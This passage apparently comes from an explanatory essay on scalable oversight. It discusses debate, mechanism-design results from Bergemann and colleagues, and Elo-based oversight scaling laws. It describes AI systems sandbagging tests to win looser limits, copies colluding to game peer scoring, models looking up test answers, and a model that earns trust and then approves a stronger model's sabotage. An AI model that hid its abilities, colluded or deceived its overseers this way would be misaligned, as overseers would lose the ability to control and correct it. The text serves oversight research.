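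This limit is the most useful one for debate because it doesn't require either side to be inclined to honesty. Alice and Bob would both lie if they could, but the judge still reaches the right conclusion because the two want opposite things and can't fake test results. The limit also deals with misleading selections of true statements, since each side can supply what the other leaves out.

Most of what AI systems write isn't evidence of this kind. The critics in the training experiments, for instance, invented quotations. An overseer would have to prevent fabrication by running the tests herself or using software to compare each quotation with its source. She could do so for many questions about a program's behaviour, but no comparable evidence exists for whether a research plan will succeed in thirty years. It is also hard to guarantee that the two systems have opposed interests, since both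 might benefit from a faulty program.

### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues place a similar limit on how an AI system can misrepresent its abilities. A model can deliberately fail a mathematics test it could have passed, but it can't pass one that is beyond its abilities. In their framework, an overseer knows neither a system's goals nor its abilities. She tests it, decides what to permit or reward, and then lets it act.

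She could choose from an enormous range of tests, conversations and reward schemes. The revelation principle simplifies this choice by showing that she could obtain any equilibrium result of such a scheme from a direct one, in which the system reports its goals and abilities, receives instructions, and does best by reporting honestly and then obeying. The proof constructs a direct scheme that recommends what a system with the reported goals and abilities would have done under the original scheme. If the system could gain by lying under the direct scheme, it could have gained in the same way under the original one.

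The principle lets the overseer conclude that if no direct scheme can produce a result, no more elaborate scheme can either, but it doesn't guarantee that AI systems will be honest. The scheme also has to prevent a combined deviation, in which a system pretends to be weak to get loose restrictions and then disobeys. The principle doesn't rule out other equilibria in which several systems collude, a problem that Bergemann and colleagues leave for future work.

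One of their examples, about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), can be put in terms of money. Suppose the right amount to spend on a project is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. Only the system learns the right amount, and it always wants to overspend by a fixed sum, called its bias. The overseer can set a spending cap, and her loss is the square of the error. A higher cap allows more necessary spending but also more overspending. If the overseer knows the bias, the best cap is $1 million minus the bias, so a system that wants to overspend by $300,000 should have a cap of $700,000.

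Systems also differ in the largest sum they are able to manage, which represents their ability. Suppose more capable systems are more biased:

| Most the system can manage | Its bias | Best cap if the overseer knew both |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $220,000 | $780,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |

The stronger system can do badly on the test on purpose, so that it is mistaken for the weaker one and gets the higher cap. To remove this incentive, the overseer can't give stronger systems tighter caps. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with ability, she can do no better than set a single cap for all systems, so the test doesn't help her. If every ability from $500,000 to $1 million were equally likely and bias rose steadily as in the table, that cap would be about $750,000.

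If more capable systems are less biased, the test lets the overseer do as well as if she knew everything about both systems. Suppose the stronger system has a bias of $100,000 and should be capped at $900,000, while the weaker one can't manage more than $800,000. The stronger system has no reason to hide its ability, and the weaker one can't fake more ability than it has.

The value of the test therefore depends on whether bias rises or falls with ability, and the model assumes that the overseer already knows which. The model also limits how systems can misrepresent their abilities, but not their goals. In another of the paper's examples, where all the systems are equally capable and any of them can claim any bias, a single cap is again the best the overseer can do, under a mild condition on the range of biases. Even the assumption about abilities requires secure tests. Some models that AISI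 evaluated tried to look up solutions online, and a system that succeeds can appear more capable than it is.

### Rewards that depend on a second system

Bergemann and colleagues also examine when a second system can keep the first one honest. Their peer scoring method rewards each system for how well its report predicts the other's. In one example, adapted here to program reviews, half of all programs are sound. Two reviewers, Ruth and Sam, both get a good impression of a sound program, but exactly one of them, chosen at random, gets a bad impression of a flawed one. Both want the overseer to install every program.

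If Ruth gets a good impression, there is a two-thirds chance that Sam did too. If she gets a bad one, she can be certain that Sam's was good. The overseer uses these beliefs to score her report:

| Ruth's report | Her score if Sam reports "good" | Her score if Sam reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| "Bad" | 1 | −1 |

If Sam is honest, Ruth expects a reward of 0.56 for honestly reporting a good impression and 0.33 for lying about it. If her impression is bad, she expects 1 for honesty and 0.78 for lying. The overseer also reduces her reward by whatever she gains from an installation, so she has no remaining reason to lie. If both reviewers are honest, the overseer installs exactly the sound programs.

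Under the general theorem, an overseer can get the systems to do anything they are able to do. But the theorem requires each possible type of system to have different beliefs about the others, and the overseer has to know what those beliefs are. Qiu and colleagues avoided the second requirement by using an expert model. The theorem also requires rewards and penalties of unlimited size, which Bergemann and colleagues consider reasonable because a reward to an AI needn't cost money. The reward formula can also depend on the true state of the world, which the overseer may never learn, although the reviewers' example doesn't need this.

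Honesty is an equilibrium, but copies may still do better by lying together. Ruth and Sam each average 0.67 if both are honest, but each gets 0.78 every time if both always report "good", and the overseer then installs every flawed program. Either could earn 1 by being the only one to report "bad", but copies that expect to make the same choice have no reason to try it, as in the earlier back-door example.

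Coupled rewards use the difference between two systems' actions to cancel their biases. Suppose a project will cost $10 million, both systems have this figure, and the overseer asks each for an estimate. One is biased toward overstating the cost by $2 million and the other toward understating it by the same amount. Without coupled rewards, they report $12 million and $8 million. The overseer doesn't know how large the biases are, but she knows they are equal and opposite, so she can work them out from the gap between the estimates. She sets rewards in advance that depend on this gap and offset whatever biases it reveals. With one choice of rewards, the systems report $10.2 million and $9.8 million, and stronger rewards bring both estimates as close to $10 million as she likes.

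The method works for other relationships between the biases, provided the overseer knows the relationship and a larger bias in one direction always goes with a larger bias in the other. If she is wrong about this, the method can fail without warning. Suppose she uses the same rewards but both systems are biased towards overstating the cost by $2 million. Both estimate $12 million, so the gap is zero and the rewards don't correct the error. If the biases are $2 million upwards and $1 million downwards, the estimates are $10.65 million and $10.35 million, and their average is still $0.5 million too high. These rewards nearly eliminate the difference between the biases but don't change their average. Copies of one model are likely to have the same bias, in which case the method corrects nothing.

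### A limited lead over the overseer

An overseer may find it easier to supervise a system that is only slightly more capable than she is. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how her chances of success fall as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games in 11. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and had the models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight.

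In the debate game, more capable judges did better on three of the four question sets. More capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because a stronger model was better at arguing both sides. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a system specialized in judging might cope with very persuasive debaters.

Their projections are less encouraging for a 400-point gap, at which oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of finding a hidden killer among the players), 10.0% in detecting a back door in a program, and 9.4% in stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Debate has the highest rate largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the first section's calculation, a judge with 51.7% accuracy would raise the probability that the winner is honest from 0.50 to only 0.51.

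These figures are projections from early-2025 models. The tested models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The researchers also prompted the models to deceive and assumed that debaters wouldn't collude. A system with its own reasons to deceive might do better than projected, and so might an overseer trained for the job.

The back-door game gives some reason for optimism. More capable models were better at producing back doors that worked, but those back doors were no more likely to escape detection. Skill at a task may therefore not bring equal skill at hiding sabotage, at least at this level. Engels and colleagues caution that the back doors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

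An overseer can try to shrink the gap by using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer would win 10 games in 11 against a system of equal ability, and a 400-point gap would reduce this to an even chance. With one model halfway between the overseer and the system, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single step. With two intermediate models, the overall chance falls to 56%. The projected success rates for 400 points already assume the best number of steps.

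The calculation assumes that a model that has failed to deceive its overseer can be trusted to oversee the next one. But a model could earn that trust by behaving well while a weaker model oversees it, and then approve whatever the next, stronger model does. The overseer's chance of success at each step would have to include the chance of detecting such a plan, and none of the four games measured that chance.
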